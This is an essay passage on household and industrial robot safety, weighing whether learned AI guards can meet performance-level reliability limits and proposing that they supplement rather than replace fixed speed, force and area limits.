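EHS Today, by contrast, argues that AI should carry no safety function. In its view, AI may choose the robot's route, but an independent system with fixed, checkable logic must keep the robot away from workers. The article bases this partly on performance levels, which rate how reliably a safety function works, including when parts fail. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

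Learned guards fail far more often than that limit allows. Suppose a hazard arises once every ten hours and a guard misses 12 per cent of hazards, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the household simulations by Choi and colleagues. The guard would fail 0.012 times per hour, 12,000 times the limit. Newer models may do much better, but they would have to improve by several orders of magnitude. To show that a guard met the limit, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

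The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard, because performance levels mainly concern faults in a safety system. A laser scanner can reach level d and still fail to detect a hand above the height it scans. For the same reason, the bear repellent accident is an awkward example for the article. The robot did what its designers intended, and a perfectly reliable distance sensor would not have recognised the can's contents.

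Many hazards in homes depend on what an object is or what state it is in. Fixed logic can limit a robot's speed and force, but it can't easily tell a knife from a toy or hot soup from cold water. A ban on learned safety functions would leave these hazards to the AI that plans the task, or with no safeguard.

A better rule would let learned functions add protection but never replace the fixed limits. A learned guard could stop the robot from handing over a knife, but it could not raise the maximum speed because it classified the room as empty. The manufacturer would have to show that the fixed limits adequately protect against collisions and crushing without the guard. Each task would still need a safe response, since an abrupt stop can spill soup or topple a humanoid.

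The same principle could apply to local rules. A certifier can't inspect every home, but can approve the range within which the rules may change after sale. The owner could lower the force limit for the vase or enlarge the area the robot must avoid around a baby's cot. Raising the force limit or opening a closed area would require new tests.
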